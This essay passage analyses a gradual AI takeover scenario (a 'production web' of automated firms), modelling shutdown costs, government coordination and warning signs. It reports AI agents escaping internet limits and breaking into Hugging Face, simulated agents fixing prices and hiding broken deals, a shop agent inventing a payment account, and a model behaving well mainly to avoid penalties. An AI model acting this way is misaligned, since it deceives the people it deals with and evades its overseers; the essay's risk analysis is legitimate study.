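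Countries have also given up something useful together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Refrigerators relied on these chemicals, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes. For a production web, the equivalent of these substitutes would be farms and power stations that people could keep running without it.

### How waiting raises the price

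Dependence and late evidence make each other worse. Suppose that shutting down the machine sector in year *t* would do 5 × 2^(*t*/2) units of harm, which doubles every two years. The harm people expect from leaving it running is 10 units in the year when evidence first appears, and rises by 10 units a year until it reaches 100. They shut it down only if this expected harm is greater than the harm of shutting it down.

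| Year | Cost of shutdown | Expected harm if evidence starts in year 1 | If it starts in year 3 | If it starts in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | – | – |
| 3 | 14.1 | 30 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 | – |
| 5 | 28.3 | 50 | 30 | – |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 7 | 56.6 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 113.1 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

If evidence starts in year 1, acting is worthwhile immediately, because the expected harm of 10 exceeds the cost of 7.1, and it remains worthwhile until year 7. If evidence starts in year 3, acting is barely worthwhile, and only in year 5. If evidence starts in year 4 or later, acting is never worthwhile. If it starts in year 6, for example, the cost is already 40 and stays above the expected harm from then on.

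Governments also need time to agree. In the discussion of Critch's 2024 post, one commenter guessed, mostly from intuition, that getting humanity ready to pause AI development would take about three years. With that delay, people who first saw evidence in year 1 would act in year 4, when the cost is still lower than the expected harm. People who first saw it in year 3 would act in year 6, when the cost and the expected harm are both 40.

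The example leaves out several things that could help people. They could ban expansion instead of shutting everything down, or prepare so that a shutdown did less harm. If spare farms and power stations cut the loss from a shutdown by three-quarters, acting would be worthwhile in year 7 even if evidence started in year 6. People could also act on a forecast before they had evidence. Accepting a loss of 7.1 in year 1 is worthwhile if they think the chance of losing 100 later is above 7.1%.

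The harm from a shutdown also can't keep doubling forever. If 100 stands for everyone's death, even a shutdown that caused a terrible famine would be less harmful than that. If the harm from a shutdown could never exceed 90, people who first saw evidence in year 6 would find it worth acting in year 15, when the expected harm of letting the companies continue reached 100. But by then they might not be able to, because the companies might resist, which the example ignores. The example also treats humanity as one decision-maker, so nobody has to worry about acting alone.

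### Whether a few governments could stop it

In the 2021 debate, Carl Shulman objected that only a handful of governments would need to act to stop the scenario, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, together about 42% of a world total of over $130 trillion. His world total appears to adjust for price differences between countries while the national figures don't, so the true share was probably closer to two-thirds. He thought AI and computing were even more concentrated.

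Acting alone is more attractive when fewer countries host most of the companies. Suppose two large countries in the ten-country example each hosted 40% of the companies. Either one could avoid 40 units of harm by closing its own companies, which is as much as it would lose by closing them. If both did it, each would lose 40 units to avoid 80, without any help from smaller countries. This assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number of companies that close, which wouldn't be true if the remaining companies could quickly grow to replace them.

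Shulman also expected extremely capable AI advisers to warn government leaders if they were going to be exterminated along with everyone else, as long as alignment worked well enough that the advisers didn't blatantly lie about it. The advisers could also help a government suppress any company that tried to overthrow it. He compared the leaders' motives to the fear of mutual nuclear destruction, which is stronger than the concern for others that people rely on to slow climate change. He allowed that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them.

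The nuclear comparison is weaker for a production web than for a robot army. A nuclear war could kill a leader within the hour, but shortages of water and food would kill leaders last, because they could buy what was left. By the time they feared for their own lives, a shutdown might be extremely expensive. An honest AI adviser could also be wrong. One commenter thought leaders might see an AI system do well in many areas and wrongly assume it was just as good in another. For example, a system that predicted steel prices perfectly might be unable to predict when a fishery would collapse.

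Kulveit and colleagues warned that people might also lose their influence over governments that no longer needed them. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Such a government might understand the danger to its citizens and still do little about it. But this loss of influence would take time too, and the governments Shulman describes could act before they stopped needing people.

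Martin, who worked with Clarke to compare takeover stories, made a different point in Shulman's favour. He thought slow stories require a greater failure of coordination than fast ones, because people have to keep letting the companies spread even when they have the chance and good reasons to stop them. In fast stories, systems go wrong suddenly, so people can fail without being especially foolish. He couldn't find an exact historical match for so much lasting foolishness, though he thought the response to Covid and the lead-up to the Second World War came close. He concluded that a slower transition would make a multipolar failure less likely, but would reduce the danger from a single AI system more.

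Martin also took some comfort from the number of times the nuclear powers have come close to war without fighting one, which he thought showed a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. Similar near misses with AI might make governments more cautious. But a production web might not cause any, because it could use up resources gradually, for example by lowering a river a few centimetres a year, without any single event that frightens leaders.

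### Critch's estimates

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China wouldn't race to the bottom, and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would give up control until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a single "world takeover". Both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the tech industry.

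Shulman accepted that the two countries might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He agreed that competition could lead companies to give badly aligned systems too much freedom, but he thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger. The main disagreement was therefore about whether governments could still fail once AI systems were honest with them.

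Critch has since become much more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimated an 85% chance that AI would lead to human extinction by about 2050. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He attributed the other 50 to people gradually handing over the Earth afterwards and dying from causes such as pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. So if humanity survived the arrival of AGI, he gave it about a 77% chance of dying out in this second way. These estimates are his personal judgements rather than results from a model.

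He also gave a new reason to expect that people would not stop. He predicted that 1% to 10% of people would willingly tolerate an economy that left humans out, and that these people would gain power until AI replaced them too. He called their attitude "successionism", meaning that they accept machines as humanity's successors. He based his prediction partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thought that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, had this attitude.

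A small group could gain a lot of power if its wealth grew faster than everyone else's. Suppose the group starts with 5% of all wealth and reinvests all its income, while everyone else reinvests half. At the growth rates Binder calculated, the group's wealth would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years and everyone else's 64-fold, leaving the group with about 46% of the total. But people who accept human extinction might still spend half their income, so Critch would need to explain why this group would save more than others. The owners of the other 95% would also have most of a decade to stop the group.

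Critch hoped that people would coordinate worldwide to protect industries that serve humans, such as healthcare, farming and education. One commenter asked how people could keep protecting these industries if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people had to keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. So this coordination has to start well before the companies can do without people.

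### What companies and governments stopped in 2026

Some AI companies stopped part of their work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

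In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the announcement came after OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

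These companies stopped some valuable work without waiting for every rival to do the same, which is evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a pause. But the pauses followed specific incidents involving systems that the companies owned and could switch off. In a production web, the damage might come from thousands of companies that each behaved normally, so no single company would have an obvious reason to stop. Pausing training also delays future models but lets a company keep earning money from its existing ones.

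On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors could help people see what the companies are doing. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives companies little assurance that their rivals will keep their promises.

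Critch and Russell also argue that auditing companies one at a time isn't enough, because the harm may come from how the companies interact. They want one or more institutions to watch computing and communications worldwide and assess whether people can still shut down or redirect the economy that algorithms run. Companies would report how they use computing power, much as they already report on money and controlled substances. Such an institution could notice a production web forming even if every company in it passed its own audit.

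Restrictions on data centres are closer to what people would have to do in Critch's story, because they limit physical growth. In 2026 Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to its electricity grid, and some local governments temporarily banned building them. These decisions show that governments will sometimes turn away investment. The restrictions may not reduce the total number of data centres, though, because developers can build in another state or generate their own power.

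None of these decisions took away anything people needed to live. A data centre waiting for a grid connection doesn't supply anyone yet, and people can manage without an AI model that is still in training. The governments in Critch's story would have to close companies that were already running farms and waterworks, which millions of people relied on every day for food and water.

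## Warning signs the stories predict and what they show today

Data centres are easy to see, so governments can refuse them grid connections. A production web would be harder to spot because it would start as ordinary companies buying and selling things. To stop one before people depended on it, governments would need to know what to look for.

A good warning sign is something we would be more likely to see if the story were coming true than if AI were merely useful and popular. High demand for data centres is a poor one, because demand would rise almost as much if people just liked chatbots as it would if automated companies were starting to displace people.

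Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a production web is forming. They think a data-centre boom is 90% likely if one is forming and 80% likely if not, so seeing the boom should raise their estimate only to about 11%. A second sign, which they think is 60% likely if a production web is forming and 10% likely if not, should raise their estimate from 10% to 40%. If they look for that second sign and don't find it, their estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%.

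Not finding a sign is reassuring only if the sign should have appeared by now. Some signs also share a cause, so finding two of them may not be much more informative than finding one.

The table gives one or two signs for each of the six assumptions. "Unmeasured" means that there are no established statistics.

| Assumption | Sign | How to measure it | Latest reading | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
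| Production closes without people | Profitable companies with no human decision-maker | Hours of human help and number of approvals per $1,000 of sales | Absent: an AI-run shop and café are losing money, and people still help | Companies hide human work by outsourcing it |
| Production closes without people | Trade in which both buyer and seller are machines | Share of purchases that no person on either side approved | Unmeasured | Trading programs have bought shares from each other for years |
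| Firms drift from their owners | Payments to owners fall while reported profits rise | Dividends and share buybacks as a share of profit, and payouts refused | Unmeasured for automated firms | Young companies keep their profits to grow |
| Competition removes firms that provide for people | Automated firms prefer automated suppliers | Send buyers matching offers that differ only in who runs the supplier | Unmeasured, though simulated buyers strongly favour fast replies | Fast service may be worth paying for |
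| Competition removes firms that provide for people | AI managers that follow the rules earn less | Run the same model with and without strict rules | Some support from simulations | The models also differ in skill |
| Resources leave human use | Necessities rise faster than median income | Cost of food, rent, water and power for a typical household | Rents have done this in many cities, for reasons older than AI | Droughts, wars and limits on building |
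| Growth exhausts resources | Automated firms reinvest their output instead of selling it to people | Follow sales through the supply chain to the final buyer | Unmeasured | Any building boom |
| Nobody stops it in time | Accounts that auditors can't follow | Ask two teams to trace the same payments separately | Unmeasured | Fraud or bad bookkeeping |
| Nobody stops it in time | Essential services with no manual fallback | Hold drills with the software switched off | Unmeasured | Backup software may be safer than tired staff |

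### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

Most of the public evidence on companies without human decision-makers comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, for example by ordering stock or emailing a supplier.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, did badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to remember the request. Anthropic also found that Claudius had told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Andon Labs was running other agents too, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to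 help.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the researchers switched to newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its customers waited longer, but it rarely had a week with losses. It also opened shops in New York and London.

The researchers also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop lost revenue that way instead. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour, which ran on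 the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In Critch's story, software replaces one layer of managers after another. This small test suggests that a second AI manager adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

People also kept the shop out of trouble. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

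The AI did worse when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin.

By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. In April 2026, Andon Labs tried something harder by opening a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm, each with its own AI manager.

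The shop's manager, Luna, started with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a local reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. The rent is $7,500 a month, and Luna has estimated that it needs sales of about $500 a day to break even, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. If Luna's budget covers the rent, five months' rent ($37,500) accounts for most of the loss.

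The café has done even worse. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that its AI manager, Mona, lost 94% of its money in under three months, going from 300,000 kronor to 18,486. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches.

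Andon Labs' co-founder says these businesses have no human "decision-makers". The agents do make many decisions. The café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. But Fortune (2026) reports that the San Francisco shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The reporter quoted by Slashdot says people still have to approve Luna's decisions, and one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

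These results are evidence against the idea that today's agents can run a company alone, but they are only weak evidence about whether a production web could start. Many human-run cafés fail too, and Andon Labs had no human-run café to compare with this one. Shops and cafés also need a lot of physical work, pay high rents and sell to people, whereas the companies in Critch's story outcompete others mainly by making faster deals with other companies.

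A better test would give an AI manager and a human team identical wholesale businesses and record the hours of human help per $1,000 of sales. If the AI's business stayed profitable while those hours fell towards zero, the warning sign would be present. More data may soon come from Pion, the platform Andon Labs uses to run its businesses, which gives agents email, phone and banking. The company opened a waiting list for outsiders in September 2026. It acknowledges that large numbers of neglected AI businesses could cause more accidents, and it wants automatic monitoring in place first.

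### Price-fixing in simulated markets

Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Early models did very badly. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that adds dishonest suppliers and delays, and averages each model's results over five runs.

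In another version, agents compete for the same customers and can email each other. In a test that Andon Labs published in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on a busy, simulated San Francisco street and soon began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182.

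TechFeed reports that Opus 5 also broke the most agreements, 11 compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, it didn't tell its partner for a week. Without being told to, it went into wholesale and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a similar plan by an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

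This behaviour is alarming, but the agents were trying to make money for the business, at the expense of competitors, suppliers and customers. That isn't the drift that would separate companies from their owners. An owner who only wanted profit might be pleased, at least until the behaviour led to prosecution. An agent that made $11,000 and then refused to hand it over would be better evidence of drift.

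In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance*, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than several other models and earned less. If rule-following models usually earned less, competing companies would have a reason to choose the others, as Hendrycks predicted. The post also suggests that Opus 4.8 behaved well mostly to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas some older models had talked about ethics. A model motivated like Opus 4.8 might behave worse when it expected nobody to check.

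But models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing two of them can't show how much honesty reduces profit. Researchers could run the same model many times, allowing price-fixing in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest. They should also add a regulator to the simulation, since the profit from a cartel depends on the chance of a fine.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to real companies. Five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic said that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models in Anthropic's own tests. Agents may behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

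### Trade between agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides the nearest experimental evidence on whether software would favour the fastest suppliers, as in Grey and Segerie's steel example. It simulates a market in which customers' agents look for services and businesses' agents make them offers. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

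If real purchasing agents behaved like this, a supplier that needed a person to approve each quote would lose most of its orders, however good its products were. But taking the first offer is bad for the buyer, so companies have a reason to fix it, for example by telling their agents to collect five offers before choosing. The warning sign would be much stronger if agents still favoured automated suppliers after companies had tried to correct this. Researchers could test for this by sending many purchasing agents offers with the same price, quality and delay, and changing only whether the supplier had human managers.

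In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start dealing with each other if nobody gave them a market. They created 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 units a day plus 0.08 per model call, and shuts down permanently when it runs out. Each day there are three cybersecurity puzzles to solve, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can send messages, vote and give each other energy, but nobody tells them to trade.

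In an initial world without paid work, agents exchanged 83 messages but never gave each other any energy. In the 12 main worlds, where agents could earn energy by solving puzzles, they made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Agents also made loans and offered puzzles in exchange for votes.

In all of the main worlds the agents elected a leader, but the leader assigned the puzzles in only half of them, and the system assigned them at random in the rest. Giving leaders this power made the agents more unequal, although fewer puzzle days went to waste. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking its promise.

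Zhang and Shang then made energy worthless in four worlds, so agents could no longer run out. Compared with matching worlds where energy mattered, transfers fell from 41 to 1 and rescues from 12 to none. The agents still competed, making 36 promises about who would get puzzles and holding 89 elections with rival candidates. In another four worlds, the researchers removed the instruction to survive but kept the energy charges, and rescues hardly changed. The agents' behavior therefore depended more on needing energy than on being told to survive.

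This gives some support to the idea that automated companies would start helping each other without a plan to do so. But the agents were a long way from supporting themselves. In the 12 main worlds, they earned 944 units of energy and were charged roughly 3,800. They lasted an average of 11 days, one day less than an agent that did nothing would have. About three-quarters of their energy came from the researchers' starting gift and the rest from puzzles the researchers supplied, whereas a closed production loop would have to make its own energy.

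### How agents hold and spend money

Companies can't trade without people if a person has to make every payment. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that an AI agent can't own assets because it has no legal identity, so a person or company has to hold its bank account or the keys to its digital wallet. Ordinary payment systems also work badly for machines, because the fee for a card payment is often at least 30 cents, 300 times the price of a service that an agent might buy for a tenth of a cent.

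Xu proposes a way around both problems using blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no bank controls. An agent could open its own wallet without showing a passport. To hire another agent, it would put money into a program that releases the payment once the work passes an automatic check. Agents would then use their earnings to rent computers and buy electricity. Xu describes this as "closed loops" in which agents can maintain themselves without human financial intermediaries. The proposal also covers agents' identities, reputations and collective decisions, but it is not a working economy, and somebody would still have to build and repair the computers.

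Existing payment tools automate part of what the stories describe. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service automatically, usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, creates a signed record of what a customer has authorized an agent to buy. Commercial products for companies tend to keep the owner in charge too. In a press release published by Business News This Week, *Blue Language Labs Launches MyOS Business for AI Agents*, the developer says that owners decide whom its agents may deal with and how much they may spend, and that agents can't expand their own permissions.

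Large totals for stablecoin transfers are poor evidence that machines trade with each other. In April 2024, stablecoin transfers totaled about $2.2 trillion, but Visa and the data company Allium counted only $149 billion, or 7%, as genuine payments. Much of the rest came from trading programs and from large traders moving money around. A person who sends the same $10 back and forth between two wallets 100 times adds $1,000 to the total without buying anything.

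The filtered figure doesn't help much either, because Visa and Allium tried to remove transfers by bots to measure how much people were using stablecoins. Someone looking for a production web would want to keep the transfers in which one company's software really bought something from another's. Identifying them would mean matching payments with deliveries and recording whether a person approved either side of the deal.

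### Whether a company can exist without people

The law generally requires a company to involve at least one person. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be human. British companies need at least one human director.

These rules may have gaps. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that in some American states a person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other legal scholars dispute this. Wyoming law lets software manage a DAO registered as a limited liability company, but the company must still have a registered agent in the state to receive legal documents.

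Closing these gaps wouldn't rule out a production web, because the companies in Critch's story keep their human boards. A human director can be a formality. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and serves as the only director of 1,000 companies has two hours a year for each. Regulators could look for people with this many directorships in company registers, which in many countries list directors by name.

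Requiring a human director is still useful because it gives courts someone to hold responsible. If several countries dropped the requirement in order to attract automated companies, much as they relax their rules in version 1c, that would be an informative warning sign and easy to see. It could come years before the companies were large enough to do serious damage.

### How much work companies hand over

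Surveys show that companies are giving more work to AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Smaller firms seem to be using AI less deeply. In a survey quoted in a Business News This Week press release, 76% of small businesses said they used AI, but only 14% had fully built it into their main operations.

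AI developers may have gone further. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work. The figure is hard to check from outside because Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

All these numbers would probably rise quickly even if AI stayed under human control, so they have the same weakness as data-centre demand. A better measure would show whether people still control the work they have handed over. Counting how often managers overrule their software isn't enough, because a drop from 5% of decisions one year to 1% the next could mean that the software has improved or that managers have stopped checking its decisions.

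A company could test whether a manager's approvals are a real check by having an auditor secretly add 100 bad decisions to those awaiting approval. If the manager catches 90, the check is real, but if the manager catches only 10, the company effectively has no human decision-maker for that work, even if its organization chart lists one.

### Which signs would come early enough

Most of these signs have not been measured, and the lack of data is a poor reason for either alarm or comfort. Some would appear too late to help, or would be visible early only to someone looking for them.

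Payments to owners could look normal for years, because shareholders in a growing company often don't ask for their money. Amazon has never paid a dividend, and investors don't generally take this as a sign that its managers have stopped working for its owners. A board could check earlier whether the software would pay by asking for an unplanned payout every year, starting while the company was small. A payment would be some evidence that the board could get its money back, and if the software delayed, the board could still replace it.

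Manual operation of essential services is worth testing early. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. A country could run part of its water supply or food distribution without AI for a day each year and see what failed. The drills would show how dependent people had become on AI. They would also keep workers in practice, which would make a later shutdown less disruptive.

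Official statistics could miss fast growth in trade between machines. Suppose this trade makes up 1% of all business purchases and doubles every year, and that the figures take two years to appear. If governments agreed to act when the published share reached 10%, the true share would already be 40%. Detailed tables of what industries buy from each other can take much longer to appear. Binder's estimate in 2026 still used production methods from 2017, and a sector that doubled annually would grow 512-fold in those nine years. Tax authorities that receive electronic invoices could produce figures within weeks if companies had to mark purchases that no person approved.

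The prices of necessities are probably the worst warning sign to wait for. In the earlier land example, rents take about three and a half years to double. Less than four months later, people can no longer afford enough farmland to feed themselves.
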